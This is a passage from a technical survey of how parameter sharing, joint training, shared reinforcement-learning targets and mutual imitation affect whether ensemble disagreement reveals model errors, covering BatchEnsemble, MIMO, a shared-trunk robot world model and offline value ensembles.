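### BatchEnsemble, dropout and MIMO

Other designs share weights throughout the network instead of splitting it into a trunk and heads. In BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, introduced, all members share a weight matrix $W$ in each layer. Member $i$ also has two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$, and its weights are

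$$\overline{W}_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top),$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. In practice, the member scales the layer's inputs by $r_i$, applies $W$, and scales the outputs by $s_i$. A layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs has 250,000 shared weights and only 1,000 numbers for each member. The members start with random signs in these vectors, which makes them differ from the beginning.

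A BatchEnsemble member can strengthen, weaken or reverse all of a unit's connections together, but it can't change one connection independently. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (2020) describes the method as ensembling over a low-rank subspace. The trunk argument doesn't apply directly, since the members' representations can differ from the first layer on. But all members rescale the same $W$, so they may well lack the same features.

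Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. If a developer leaves dropout on after training, each random pattern of active units, or mask, acts as an ensemble member. The members share the same weights, so they can differ only in which units are active.

Part of the disagreement between them simply reflects the dropout rate. Suppose the final layer computes $\sum_i w_i a_i$ from activations $a_i$. With dropout at rate $p$, and the usual rescaling to keep the average output unchanged, the variance across masks is

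$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i (w_i a_i)^2.$$

Raising the rate from 10% to 50% would triple the spread on every input, even though the network has learned nothing new.

Wen and colleagues compared these methods with four separate networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs in 100 classes. They measured calibration by the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

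| | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Calibration gap, CIFAR-10 | Calibration gap, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 95.3% | 78.3% | 3.27 | 9.28 |
| Dropout masks | 95.7% | 78.9% | 2.89 | 8.99 |
| BatchEnsemble | 95.9% | 80.3% | 2.37 | 8.89 |
| Separate networks | 96.3% | 81.0% | 2.32 | 6.82 |

On CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble achieved about three-quarters of the accuracy gain from separate networks but only a sixth of their improvement in calibration. A developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that sharing parameters did little harm. On CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble achieved nearly all of the improvement in calibration, so the loss varies by task.

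Wen and colleagues also found that, with the full CIFAR-10 training set, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed less often than separate networks but more often than dropout masks. With half of the training data or less, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed about as often as separate networks. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on few examples leaves weights close to their starting values, so different starting points matter more. Dropout masks disagreed about as often whether the network was trained on 100%, 50% or 20% of the data. This is a drawback in a warning, which should become more frequent when a model has less training data. Dropout was applied just before the final classifier in this comparison, so the masks had much the same limits as heads on a trunk.

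#### Subnetworks inside one network

MIMO (multi-input multi-output) comes closest to separate networks. Havasi and colleagues widened a network's first layer to take several images at once and gave it one output per image. During training the images are unrelated, and each output must predict the label of its own image. The other images don't help with that, so the network learns to process each image separately. To use the ensemble, a developer enters the same image in every position and averages the outputs.

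Havasi and colleagues checked the separation by changing one input image at a time. Almost every internal unit responded to only one of the images, so the network had split into subnetworks. These disagreed about as often as independently trained networks, although modifying the network added only 0.03% to the number of parameters.

Even if subnetworks disagree as often as separate networks, their disagreement may reveal a smaller share of their errors. The subnetworks compete for one network's capacity, and each became less accurate as their number grew. In the earlier two-class example, two networks each erred on 10% of inputs and disagreed on 10%, so disagreement revealed half of each one's errors. If two subnetworks also disagreed on 10% but each erred on 12%, disagreement would reveal 42% of each one's errors.

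### A robot model with a shared trunk

The most detailed test of a shared trunk concerns RWM-U, a world model (a learned simulator) that Li, Krause and Hutter built to predict the movements of a four-legged robot. Disagreement among its five ensemble members reduces the reward for a controller that learns inside the simulator. This discourages the controller from relying on situations where the simulator may be wrong.

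The five members are heads on one trunk. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Joyjeet Singh counted 636,672 shared parameters and 77,492 in each head, so any two members share 89% of their parameters. Singh rebuilt the model, trained it on the released robot data, and compared it with an ensemble of five complete models trained from different seeds.

For predictions one step ahead, the squared error of the shared-trunk ensemble was 7.6 times what its spread implied, compared with 2.6 times for the independent ensemble. Both ratios should have been 1, so independence removed much of the problem but not all of it. These figures come from only four trajectories from two held-out recordings. With four trajectories, the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, so even a perfectly consistent difference can't reach statistical significance.

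The gap was much wider 100 steps ahead, which is how far the simulator predicts when a controller trains in it. With a shared trunk, the average error was 10.5 times the spread, about double the 5.2 already given for independent members. A well-calibrated normal distribution would give a ratio of 0.8.

This improvement combines a wider spread with a smaller error. On the same four trajectories, Singh separated the two:

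| Steps ahead | Spread larger by | Error smaller by | Ratio of error to spread improved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56× | 0.97× | 1.52× |
| 100 | 1.65× | 1.23× | 2.03× |
| 368 | 1.49× | 1.70× | 2.53× |

At one step, the independent members were no more accurate than the heads, so the whole improvement in the ratio came from their wider spread. The ratio improved most at 368 steps, but more than half of that improvement came from better predictions, and the spread increased less than it did at 100 steps.

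Singh then repeated the comparison with each of the ten recordings held out in turn, which gave 20 trajectories. Training the members independently improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 1.8 at 100 steps, and it raised the share of outcomes within one spread of the prediction by 6 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison, even though the independent ensemble had only three members and the shared trunk had five heads.

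The independent members also had 3.5 times as many parameters in total and were trained on the data in different orders. Singh tried narrower independent models to match the capacity of the shared-trunk ensemble. The improvement was again about 1.8 times, but four trajectories were too few for the test to reliably detect an improvement of that size. The results therefore put a rough upper limit on the harm from the shared trunk but don't show how much of the difference it caused.

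#### Ranking errors

Disagreement in the released RWM-U model was far too small, but it ranked errors well. Over 20 trajectories, its rank correlation with the error was 0.90 at 100 steps. It also beat a simple step counter at every distance from eight steps up, a relevant comparison because errors tend to grow as a forecast goes on. On 70 shorter stretches of data, disagreement had an ordinary correlation of 0.68 with error, compared with 0.40 for the size of the model's predicted movement, which can be calculated without an ensemble.

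Disagreement succeeded partly because it identified difficult trajectories. It was worse at identifying when the model was most wrong within a trajectory. Over 368 steps, the ordinary correlation between disagreement and error was 0.61, but it fell to 0.42 after Singh removed the differences between trajectories and between forecast steps.

No file lists the released model's training data, so it may have included these same recordings. But in the models Singh trained, disagreement also ranked errors better than a step counter did on held-out recordings.

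This is consistent with the trunk argument, because a spread that is too small by the same factor everywhere still ranks errors correctly. A shared trunk damages the ranking when the information it omits matters much more for some inputs than for others. This dataset covers only one robot with one gait on flat ground, so a good ranking there is weak evidence that the ranking would hold on ice, for example.

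#### Feeding back the average prediction

RWM-U had a second fault, unrelated to sharing weights. To predict 100 steps ahead, it predicts one step, treats the result as the new state, and repeats. At each step, the released code averages the five members' predictions and feeds that average back to every member. The spread after 100 steps is therefore only the spread of five one-step predictions from the same state.

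Suppose three members predict a robot's position, and each step adds errors of 0, 1 and 2 mm to their respective predictions. If each member continues from its own prediction, their errors after 100 steps are 0, 100 and 200 mm. The average is then wrong by 100 mm, and the spread is 82 mm, which roughly matches that error. If every member instead restarts from the average at each step, the average is still wrong by 100 mm after 100 steps, but the spread remains 0.8 mm.

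Singh changed the code so that each member continued from its own predictions. On the four held-out trajectories, the share of outcomes within one spread of the prediction at 100 steps was:

| | Average fed back | Each member's own prediction fed back |
|---|---|---|
| Shared trunk | 8% | 46% |
| Independent members | 15% | 60% |

The target coverage is 68%. Changing the feedback helped far more than replacing the shared trunk, and doing both worked best. On the released model, the same change raised coverage from 4.6% to 33%.

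The correction requires each member to run the trunk on its own history, so the ensemble still saves memory but loses most of its saving in computation. The correction may also be unnecessary for the original purpose, because in Singh's reading of the method that RWM-U follows, the penalty only has to reflect the error of the next step from wherever the controller is. Singh didn't train a controller, so the study doesn't show whether either fault makes robots perform worse.

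### The case for sharing

Sharing parameters can make an ensemble much smaller and faster to train. Five complete copies of the robot model's trunk and head have 3.6 million parameters, compared with 1.0 million for one trunk and five heads. Four BatchEnsemble members need about 10% more parameters than one network, while four separate networks need 300% more. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) reported that, in reinforcement learning from recorded data, an ensemble of 64 heads trained eight times as fast as 64 separate networks. The savings matter most for large models, which is why developers put several reward heads on one language model. The robot model is small enough that Singh could train five independent copies in about five hours on two processor cores.

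BatchEnsemble needs little extra memory, but it saves less computation because every member still processes the input through the full network. Wen and colleagues report a threefold speed-up over four separate networks, which comes from running the members in parallel on a graphics processor. Havasi and colleagues object that BatchEnsemble still needs several forward passes, while MIMO needs one.

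A fair comparison would give the separate networks the same resources, perhaps by making each one smaller. Wen and colleagues did this for memory, replacing their 32-layer networks with four separate 14-layer ones. On CIFAR-100 the small networks reached 79.1% accuracy, below BatchEnsemble's 80.3%, although they used slightly more memory. But BatchEnsemble ran each image through 32 layers for every member, so it used more than twice as much computation. The comparison covered only accuracy, so it doesn't show which ensemble would have caught more errors with the same resources.

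### Partial remedies

A developer who lacks the compute for separate networks can try to make the heads on a shared trunk differ more. Three common ideas are to add a fixed random function to each head, to train the heads on different data, and to split the network earlier.

#### Random prior functions

Osband and colleagues proposed randomised prior functions in 2018. Each member adds the outputs of two networks, one trainable and one with fixed random weights. The trainable network learns to cancel the random output wherever there are data. Elsewhere the random output remains, so the members disagree.

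On a shared trunk, the result depends on what the random function takes as input. If it takes the trunk's representation, the earlier argument still applies, because two inputs with the same representation still produce the same outputs. If it takes the raw input, disagreement can reveal some of what the trunk omits. Let $p_j$ be the random function of member $j$ and $\beta$ its weight. Suppose the trunk is fixed, and each head is flexible enough to minimize the squared error. For an input $x$ with representation $z$, member $j$ then outputs

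$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid z] + \beta\left(p_j(x) - \mathbb{E}[p_j \mid z]\right),$$

where both averages cover the training examples with representation $z$, and $y$ is their correct output. The head can cancel only the average of the random function over those examples.

In the CT example, suppose that 99% of the training scans with the same representation are identical normal scans and 1% are identical scans with a small bleed. Each head cancels nearly all of its random function on the normal scans, but almost none of the difference between the function's values on the two kinds of scan. The spread of the heads' outputs is therefore 99 times as large on the scans with a bleed, even though the average output still favours "no bleed". However, a random function responds to every difference between scans. If the trunk rightly ignores brightness, an unusually bright scan could cause the same disagreement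 as a missed bleed.

Singh gives randomised prior functions as an example of ensembles with shared trunks but doesn't test them. The derivation suggests these functions could help if they take raw inputs, but labelled data are needed to tell whether the extra warnings are worth the false alarms.

#### Separate data for each head

A developer can also give each head its own random resample of the training data. RWM-U calls its members a bootstrap ensemble, which implies this kind of resampling. But Singh found that the released code resamples only when the robot is still collecting data, not in the offline training that the study reproduced.

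The closest evidence comes from separate networks. Lee and colleagues measured how often at least one member of an ensemble was right, which also gives the share of images on which all members fail. Four networks with different initial weights all failed on 10.1% of CIFAR-10 images and 21.4% of CIFAR-100 images. When each network was also trained on its own resample of the data, the networks became less accurate, and these figures rose to 10.7% and 24.8%.

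The damage might be smaller with a shared trunk. Each resample omits about 37% of the examples, but four resamples together include 98% of them, so the trunk would still learn from nearly all the data. The heads would probably disagree more, but they would still rely on the trunk's representation, so resampling can't recover information that the trunk has lost.

#### Branching earlier

Splitting the network nearer the input deals with the cause more directly, because the members then share only the first layers, which tend to detect simple patterns such as edges. Each member has its own later layers, so information that one member loses in those layers may still be available to the others.

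Lee and colleagues varied how many layers ensemble members shared before branching, and tested the ensembles on ImageNet. With one architecture, an ensemble of five separate networks reached 59.5% accuracy. Sharing only the first layer gave 59.6%, sharing three gave 58.4%, and sharing all five convolutional layers gave 55.3%, which was worse than a single network's 56.8%. With a second architecture, ensembles of four members reached about 65.6% at every branching point tried, compared with 64.1% for separate networks.

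Lee and colleagues report that each branch of the second architecture was 2 to 3 points more accurate than an independently trained network, yet the ensemble improved by only about 1.5 points. Averaging therefore helped less than it did with separate networks, which suggests that the branches' errors overlapped more. Sharing parameters made the members more accurate but probably also weakened their disagreement.

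Branching early also saves few parameters, because the shared first layers contain few of them. The best TreeNet had only 7% fewer parameters than separate networks. Newer designs such as *NeuroTrails* (2025) make the branches themselves smaller by using sparse heads, which have fewer connections, and the developer can choose where the network splits. The most accurate branching point may not be the one that exposes the most errors, so a developer choosing it for error detection would have to count how often all the branches fail together at each depth.

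## Members trained on a common loss or common targets

Members that share no weights can still influence one another during training. A developer might train them to make their average output accurate, calculate their training targets from one another's predictions, or train them to imitate one another. Each method changes how much the members disagree, and the change may have little to do with how often they are wrong.

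### The combined loss

Diversity is the average loss of the members minus the loss of their combined prediction. Let $M$ members output $f_1, \dots, f_M$, with average $\bar f$, and let $y$ be the right answer. For squared error,

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_j (f_j-y)^2}_{\text{average loss}} = \underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{combined loss}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_j (f_j-\bar f)^2}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

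This follows from writing $f_j - y$ as $(f_j - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$ and squaring it. The cross terms add up to zero because the members' differences from their average add up to zero. If the right answer is 10 and two members output 9 and 13, the average loss is 5, the combined loss is 1 and the diversity is 4.

For squared error, diversity is therefore the same thing as disagreement. The combined loss equals the average loss minus the diversity, so training that minimizes the combined loss rewards members for disagreeing as well as for being right. Jeffares and colleagues studied the whole range between independent and joint training with the objective

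$$\mathcal{L}^\beta = (1-\beta)\cdot\text{average loss} + \beta\cdot\text{combined loss} = \text{average loss} - \beta\cdot\text{diversity}.$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives independent training, and $\beta = 1$ gives fully joint training.

The same definition of diversity works for classifiers, but a monitor can't always calculate it. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right class, $k^*$. If the ensemble averages its members' probabilities, diversity is

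$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_j \log\frac{\bar p(k^*)}{p_j(k^*)},$$

which depends only on the probabilities for the right class. Suppose two members each give the right class a probability of 0.5, but one gives the remainder to "cat" and the other to "dog". Their diversity is zero although their predictions differ. If the ensemble instead averages the raw scores that the members convert into probabilities, diversity is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the combined prediction and each member's, and calculating it requires no labels.

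### Learner collusion

Suppose two members output $f_1 = m + b$ and $f_2 = m - b$. Their average is $m$ for any offset $b$, and their disagreement is $b^2$. The objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L}^\beta = (m-y)^2 + (1-\beta)\,b^2.$$

With independent training, the penalty on the offset is $b^2$, so training pushes the offset towards zero. At $\beta = 0.9$ the penalty is a tenth as large, and at $\beta = 1$ it disappears, so every offset gives the same loss. When $\beta$ is above 1, a larger offset always lowers the objective. Jeffares and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of losses, the objective has no minimum when $\beta > 1$, and they advise against such values.

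In learner collusion, members trained on a common loss add opposite offsets to their predictions, and these cancel in the average. The offsets are a by-product of the loss. If two members shift the same prediction by $+b$ and $-b$, their disagreement is $b^2$ whether the average is right or wrong, so it carries no information about error.

For squared error, the objective is also proportional to that of independent training on a shifted target,

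$$\tilde y = y - \alpha(\bar f - y), \qquad \beta = 1 - \frac{1}{(1+\alpha)^2}.$$

If the right answer is 10 and the ensemble's average is 11, then at $\beta = 0.75$, $\alpha$ is 1 and every member's target is 9. At $\beta = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is 9 and the target is 1. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the target depends more on the ensemble's current error and less on the right answer.

#### Tests for collusion

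Jeffares and colleagues looked for collusion in ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four tabular regression datasets. They raised $\beta$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Diversity on test data stayed fairly low for most values, then rose sharply as $\beta$ approached 1, often to well above the ensemble's squared error. The shifted targets may explain the sudden rise, since $\alpha$ grows without limit near $\beta = 1$.

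Next, they removed the simplest kind of offset. For each member, they calculated the average difference between its outputs and the ensemble's, then subtracted it from each of that member's outputs. This subtraction leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, but at $\beta = 1$ it typically removed about half of the diversity. The other half could include real differences between the members as well as offsets that vary from input to input.

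Offsets cancel only if all the members are present, so Jeffares and colleagues also dropped 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random after training. Error rose sharply at the values of $\beta$ where diversity had surged, but it hardly changed at other values. The outputs of members in such an ensemble make sense only in combination, so one member's output can't serve as an independent check on another's.

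One possible remedy is to drop random members during training too, so that the remaining ones can't rely on a fixed set of other members. On CIFAR-10, dropping a large enough share reduced diversity, but each member then trained on fewer examples and became less accurate, which cancelled the benefit.

#### Why joint training is less accurate

Joint training reduced accuracy for all eight network architectures that Jeffares and colleagues tried on ImageNet. The drop ranged from 4.2 percentage points for three ResNet-34s to 13.6 points for five SqueezeNets. The ensemble from the first section, five ResNet-18s, dropped 5.4 points.

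Joint training is not always harmful. On a dataset about Facebook posts, diversity rose sharply but the ensemble's error barely changed, apparently because one feature contained nearly all the useful information. Ensembles of simple convolutional networks had their lowest test loss on CIFAR-10 at intermediate values of $\beta$, so partly joint training may sometimes help.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Jeffares and colleagues think that colluding members overfit. On the CIFAR datasets, the gap between training and test loss grew much wider with joint training, and diversity rose early in training, before the members became accurate. *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (2026) instead attributes the problem to optimization. In its experiments, minimizing the combined loss directly left that loss higher on the training data than minimizing the interpolated objective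 did, which overfitting can't explain. The paper argues that members can split the same combined prediction between them in many ways, which makes a good solution harder to find. Jeffares and colleagues also saw slower progress on the training data, so both causes may contribute.

*Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) objects that collusion brings no benefit, because if members move apart without changing the combined loss, their average loss must rise by as much as their diversity. This is correct, and the formula for $\mathcal{L}^\beta$ also shows that at $\beta = 1$ an offset neither raises nor lowers the loss. The objection therefore casts doubt on the idea that joint training actively favours offsets, but not on the finding that they appear. The paper also argues that penalizing each member's own loss can prevent useful extreme predictions, and it reports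 record results from joint training in decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings.

The dispute matters more for accuracy than for error detection. Whichever account is right, the members' disagreement can change a lot while the ensemble's answers stay the same.

#### Consequences for error detection

Jeffares and colleagues measured accuracy and diversity, not how well disagreement detects errors. Direct comparisons of detection rates under joint and independent training are hard to find, so any conclusion about detection is an inference from the algebra and the evidence of collusion.

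The algebra shows how even a constant offset could spoil a useful warning. Suppose two members would naturally differ from their average by $u$ in opposite directions, and joint training adds an offset $b$. Their outputs are $m + b + u$ and $m - b - u$, and their disagreement is $(b+u)^2$. In this made-up example, disagreement identifies the errors perfectly until the offset is added:

| Input | Error of the average | $u$ | Disagreement, $b = 0$ | Disagreement, $b = 4$ |
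|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 9 |

With the offset, the members disagree least on the third input, even though the ensemble gets it wrong. The offset also makes disagreement high on every input, so any alarm threshold taken from an independent ensemble is useless.

A developer can repair this damage without labels by subtracting each member's average offset, as Jeffares and colleagues did. Offsets that depend on the input are harder to remove. If two members differ by 8 on one kind of CT scan and by 2 on another, their outputs alone don't show whether the difference reflects uncertainty or collusion. About half of the diversity remained after the subtraction, and this remainder is therefore the larger concern for monitoring.

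In classification, collusion could produce false alarms. Suppose that in a two-class task, one member gives the right class a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.25. The average is 0.60, so the ensemble is right, but its members output different labels. If this happened often, disagreement would catch many errors only because it flagged so many inputs, whether the ensemble was right or wrong.

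Even without collusion, greater diversity among members does not always give a better warning of error. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether ordinary deep ensembles could recognize images unlike their training data. On some large-scale datasets, a score based on the members' diversity did 30–40% worse, by a standard measure of false positives, than the uncertainty in a single network's probabilities. They did not test joint training, and a model does not necessarily get an unfamiliar image wrong. But their result is a reason to be sceptical of any training method whose main evidence of success is that its members disagree more.

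### Shared targets in reinforcement learning

In the methods above, the training targets are right answers supplied by people, but in some kinds of reinforcement learning they come from the ensemble's own predictions, which gives errors another way to spread between members.

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller from a fixed record of past behaviour, without letting it try anything new. Many methods also train a value network, $Q(s,a)$, to predict the total future reward if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then continues as usual. A discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

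The record doesn't contain the right values, so training has to estimate them. Each recorded step consists of a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. If $\pi(s')$ is the action that the controller would take next, the training target for $Q(s,a)$ is

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s')).$$

For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.9, the robot receives a reward of 1, and the network predicts a further 20 from the next state, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. Training repeats this many times, so predictions about later states, including their errors, gradually influence predictions about earlier ones.

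The controller learns to choose actions with high predicted values, including actions whose values the network overestimates because they are missing from the record. As with reward models, one remedy is to train an ensemble and subtract the spread of its predictions from their average. Ghasemipour and colleagues studied whether to subtract the spread only at the end or also in the training targets.

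With independent targets, member $i$ learns from its own predictions:

$$y_i = r + \gamma\,Q_i(s', \pi(s')).$$

With shared targets, every member learns from the same cautious estimate:

$$y = r + \gamma\left(\operatorname{mean}_j Q_j(s', \pi(s')) - \operatorname{std}_j Q_j(s', \pi(s'))\right).$$

In both cases, the score that guides the controller is the final mean minus the final spread (std). A common variant of shared targets uses the lowest of the members' predictions instead of the mean minus the spread. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that earlier work usually used shared targets, although the two versions of their code differed by only two lines.

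#### Uncertainty about later states

Suppose a robot has to cross an unfamiliar area, and one ensemble member overestimates the area's value while another underestimates it. With independent targets, each member's own estimate is used to train its values for earlier states, so the members' estimates of whether to head for the area also differ. With shared targets, all members are trained toward the same value for each recorded step. Their uncertainty about the area lowers that value but doesn't make their estimates for the earlier states differ. Feeding the average prediction back to all members had a similar effect in the robot simulator described in the previous section.

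Ghasemipour and colleagues prove a version of this for infinitely wide networks. Each network starts from random weights, and one round of training doesn't fully erase their effect. Let $\delta_i(x)$ be what remains in member $i$'s prediction for a state and action $x$, and let $\sigma(x)$ be its standard deviation across members. Repeated training carries this remainder from $x'$ back to $x$ with some weight $w(x,x')$. After many rounds, the penalties are

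$$\text{independent targets:}\quad \operatorname{std}_i\Big(\sum_{x'} w(x,x')\,\delta_i(x')\Big),$$

$$\text{shared targets:}\quad \sum_{x'} w(x,x')\,\sigma(x').$$

With independent targets, the method takes the standard deviation after training has carried each member's remainder back. The penalty is then a standard deviation, so it can't be negative. With shared targets, the method takes the standard deviation first and then carries it back using weights that can be negative. The resulting penalty can therefore be negative, and subtracting a negative penalty raises the predicted value.

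Negative weights arise even when a straight line is drawn through two data points, at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, and extended back to $x = 0$. Lowering the point at $x = 2$ reduces the line's slope and raises its value at $x = 0$. Similarly, a cautious target at one input can make a network's predictions more optimistic at another.

Suppose the weights are 1 for the current state and either −0.8 or 0.8 for a later one, the standard deviations are 1 and 3, and the remainders in the two states are unrelated. The results for the current state are:

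| Weight on the later state | Final spread, independent | Final spread, shared | Total penalty, independent | Total penalty, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.6 | −1.4 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

With independent targets, the spread is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.8^2 \times 3^2} = 2.6$ in both rows. With shared targets, it is only 1, because the members no longer disagree about the effect of the later state. The total penalty is then 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.4 in the first row, which is a bonus of 1.4, and 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 in the second. Shared targets can therefore make a controller either too optimistic or too cautious. If no weight is negative, the shared penalty is at least as large as the independent one, because the standard deviation of a sum can't exceed the sum of the standard deviations.

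#### How often the penalty becomes a bonus

Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 small problems with linear models to show that the reversal does not require infinitely wide networks. Each problem had 25 recorded steps with random states, actions and rewards. They excluded runs in which training might not have converged. In 221 of the runs, the intended penalty was a bonus for at least one state and action. The reversal is therefore easy to produce, but random data with so few steps can't show how common it is in practice.

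Ghasemipour and colleagues also tested whether the spread of predictions shows where data is missing. In a simulated corridor from −1 to 1, a controller always moved 0.1 to the right and earned a reward near the right-hand end. They removed all data between −0.33 and 0.33. Predictions should be certain for positions right of this gap, become less certain from right to left within it, and stay uncertain left of it, because the controller still has to cross the gap from there. The spread of 64 networks with independent targets followed this pattern closely.

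In the corridor, the shared-target methods also approximated the lower bound from independent targets reasonably well. When Ghasemipour and colleagues made the networks much wider under the setup the theorem assumes, the spread almost disappeared, but it kept the desired pattern under a different setup that lets very wide networks learn features from the data. The theorem explains how shared targets can fail, but its assumptions leave out something that makes the spread useful in real networks.

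#### Results on walking and maze tasks

The difference was clearest in the antmaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to get from one corner of a maze to the opposite one. The recorded runs follow arbitrary paths, and the only reward is for reaching the goal, so the controller has to combine pieces of different runs. Shared targets failed completely with both 4 and 64 members, whether the target was the minimum or the mean minus the spread.

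Ensembles trained on independent targets scored higher than the best earlier method on two datasets from the largest maze. With 64 members they scored 72.6 and 71.4, and with four members 46.8 and 58.2, while the earlier method scored 39.6 and 47.5. The ensemble scores are for the best settings at each size, and smaller ensembles were more sensitive to the settings.

Shared targets did better on the twelve Gym datasets, in which simulated robots run, hop or walk. With four members, the mean minus the spread still did worse than a single network. The study's main text reports that shared minimum targets did as well as independent ones, but an appendix describes them as significantly worse than independent targets and about equal to a single network. With 64 members, performance dropped significantly on seven of the twelve datasets with shared minimum targets and stayed the same with independent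 targets. The drop is plausible because the lowest of 64 predictions is usually lower than the lowest of four, so adding members makes the targets more conservative.

Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that the Gym tasks are easier because their data cover a narrow range of behaviour, so a controller can do well by staying close to that behaviour. Narrow data also limit what an ensemble can detect. If the data contain only expert behaviour, the members have not been trained on bad actions and can't predict the values of those actions well. In such cases the method needed an extra penalty on actions outside the data.

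They also gave independent targets to three kinds of ensemble that share weights: separate heads on a shared trunk, MIMO and BatchEnsemble. BatchEnsemble did best of the three on the Gym tasks. In the mazes, all three failed at most settings, with either 4 or 64 members. Independent targets were therefore not enough when members shared most of their weights. With 64 members, heads on a shared trunk trained eight times as fast as separate networks, MIMO about 5.5 times as fast and BatchEnsemble about 2.6 times as fast.

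#### Later work

Later researchers have adopted the distinction but haven't always agreed on the explanation. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*, used ten value networks, with shared minimum targets for walking tasks and independent targets for mazes. They report that independent targets also worked better for the mazes in their own experiments, but they attribute this to excessive caution, because shared targets discourage a controller from trying unfamiliar actions that the maze requires. The second row of the table above shows how this could happen, and both problems could occur in the same task.

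*Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses independent targets to obtain an accurate lower bound on the predicted value. This shows that the advice has spread, but it is weaker evidence for independent targets than a comparison with shared targets would be.

Shared targets don't make disagreement useless either. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) trained ten value networks on shared minimum targets in one of the Gym tasks and compared their spread on recorded and random actions. It interprets the difference as uncertainty caused by limited data. This fits the theory, in which shared targets remove only the disagreement that members would otherwise inherit from later states. Losing that disagreement is serious in a maze, where much of the risk lies many steps ahead.

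Apart from the comparisons of spread, all these results are controller scores. A controller can fail because the penalty is too large, even if disagreement ranks the value network's errors correctly. The maze results are strong evidence that shared targets make an ensemble worse for choosing actions, but only indirect evidence that its disagreement detects fewer errors.

### Members that imitate each other

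In mutual learning, two networks train side by side, and each learns from the other's predictions as well as from the labels. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their predicted probabilities and $k^*$ is the right class, the loss for the first network is

$$-\log p_1(k^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_2 \,\|\, p_1).$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions match. The second network has the same loss with the roles reversed. Co-distillation applies the idea to several copies of a model trained in parallel, each learning to match the average prediction of the others. The purpose is usually to improve accuracy by giving each network more information than the labels contain. For example, a photograph may be labeled only as a husky, while another network's probabilities also indicate that it looks a little like a wolf.

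The second term is a problem for error detection because it penalizes disagreement directly. A negative $\beta$ in the objective $\mathcal{L}^\beta$ has much the same effect, since it adds a multiple of the diversity to the average loss instead of subtracting it. Jeffares and colleagues cite a related method from 2015 that penalizes the divergence between each member and the ensemble.

A simple model shows the effect on numerical outputs. Suppose independent training would lead two members to output $a_1$ and $a_2$ on some input, and imitation adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the difference between them. The members then minimize

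$$(f_1-a_1)^2 + (f_2-a_2)^2 + \lambda(f_1-f_2)^2.$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$f_1 - f_2 = \frac{a_1-a_2}{1+2\lambda},$$

while the average stays at $(a_1+a_2)/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the difference between the members shrinks to a third and their disagreement to a ninth, but the ensemble's error doesn't change. If $\lambda$ has the same effect on every input, disagreement still ranks the inputs in the same order, and rescaling it would repair the damage.

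Rescaling can't help a monitor that receives only labels. Suppose that, without imitation, two classifiers would put the probability of a bleed on a CT scan at 0.8 and 0.4. After imitation with $\lambda = 1$, they put it at 0.67 and 0.53. Both now output "bleed", so the monitor no longer receives conflicting labels.

#### Better accuracy, worse detection

Imitation may still be worthwhile if members mostly copy right answers. Take the two models from the section on measurement, which each erred on 100 of 1,000 inputs and disagreed on 110. Suppose imitation makes them agree on 88 of the 110 disputed inputs, leaves 11 errors unique to each model, and changes nothing else. The outcome depends on how often they settle on the right answer:

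| | Errors per model | Detection rate | Error rate when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 100 | 55% | 5.1% |
| Half of the 88 settled correctly | 100 | 11% | 9.1% |
| Three-quarters settled correctly | 78 | 14% | 6.9% |
| All settled correctly | 56 | 20% | 4.6% |

In the third row, each model makes 22% fewer errors, but disagreement detects 14% of the errors instead of 55%, and agreement is less reliable than before. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss both of these losses. For agreement to become more reliable, the models trained with imitation would have to agree on the correct answer for about 95% of the inputs on which only the independent pair disagreed. A developer could measure this share by training the same two networks with and without imitation and checking those inputs.

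#### Co-teaching

Networks can also grow alike without any term in the loss that rewards agreement. Co-teaching trains two networks on data that contain many wrong labels. In each batch, each network selects the examples on which its loss is lowest, because their labels are more likely to be right, and the other network trains on them. The exchange helps only while the networks make different mistakes, since each can then reject wrong labels that the other would have accepted.

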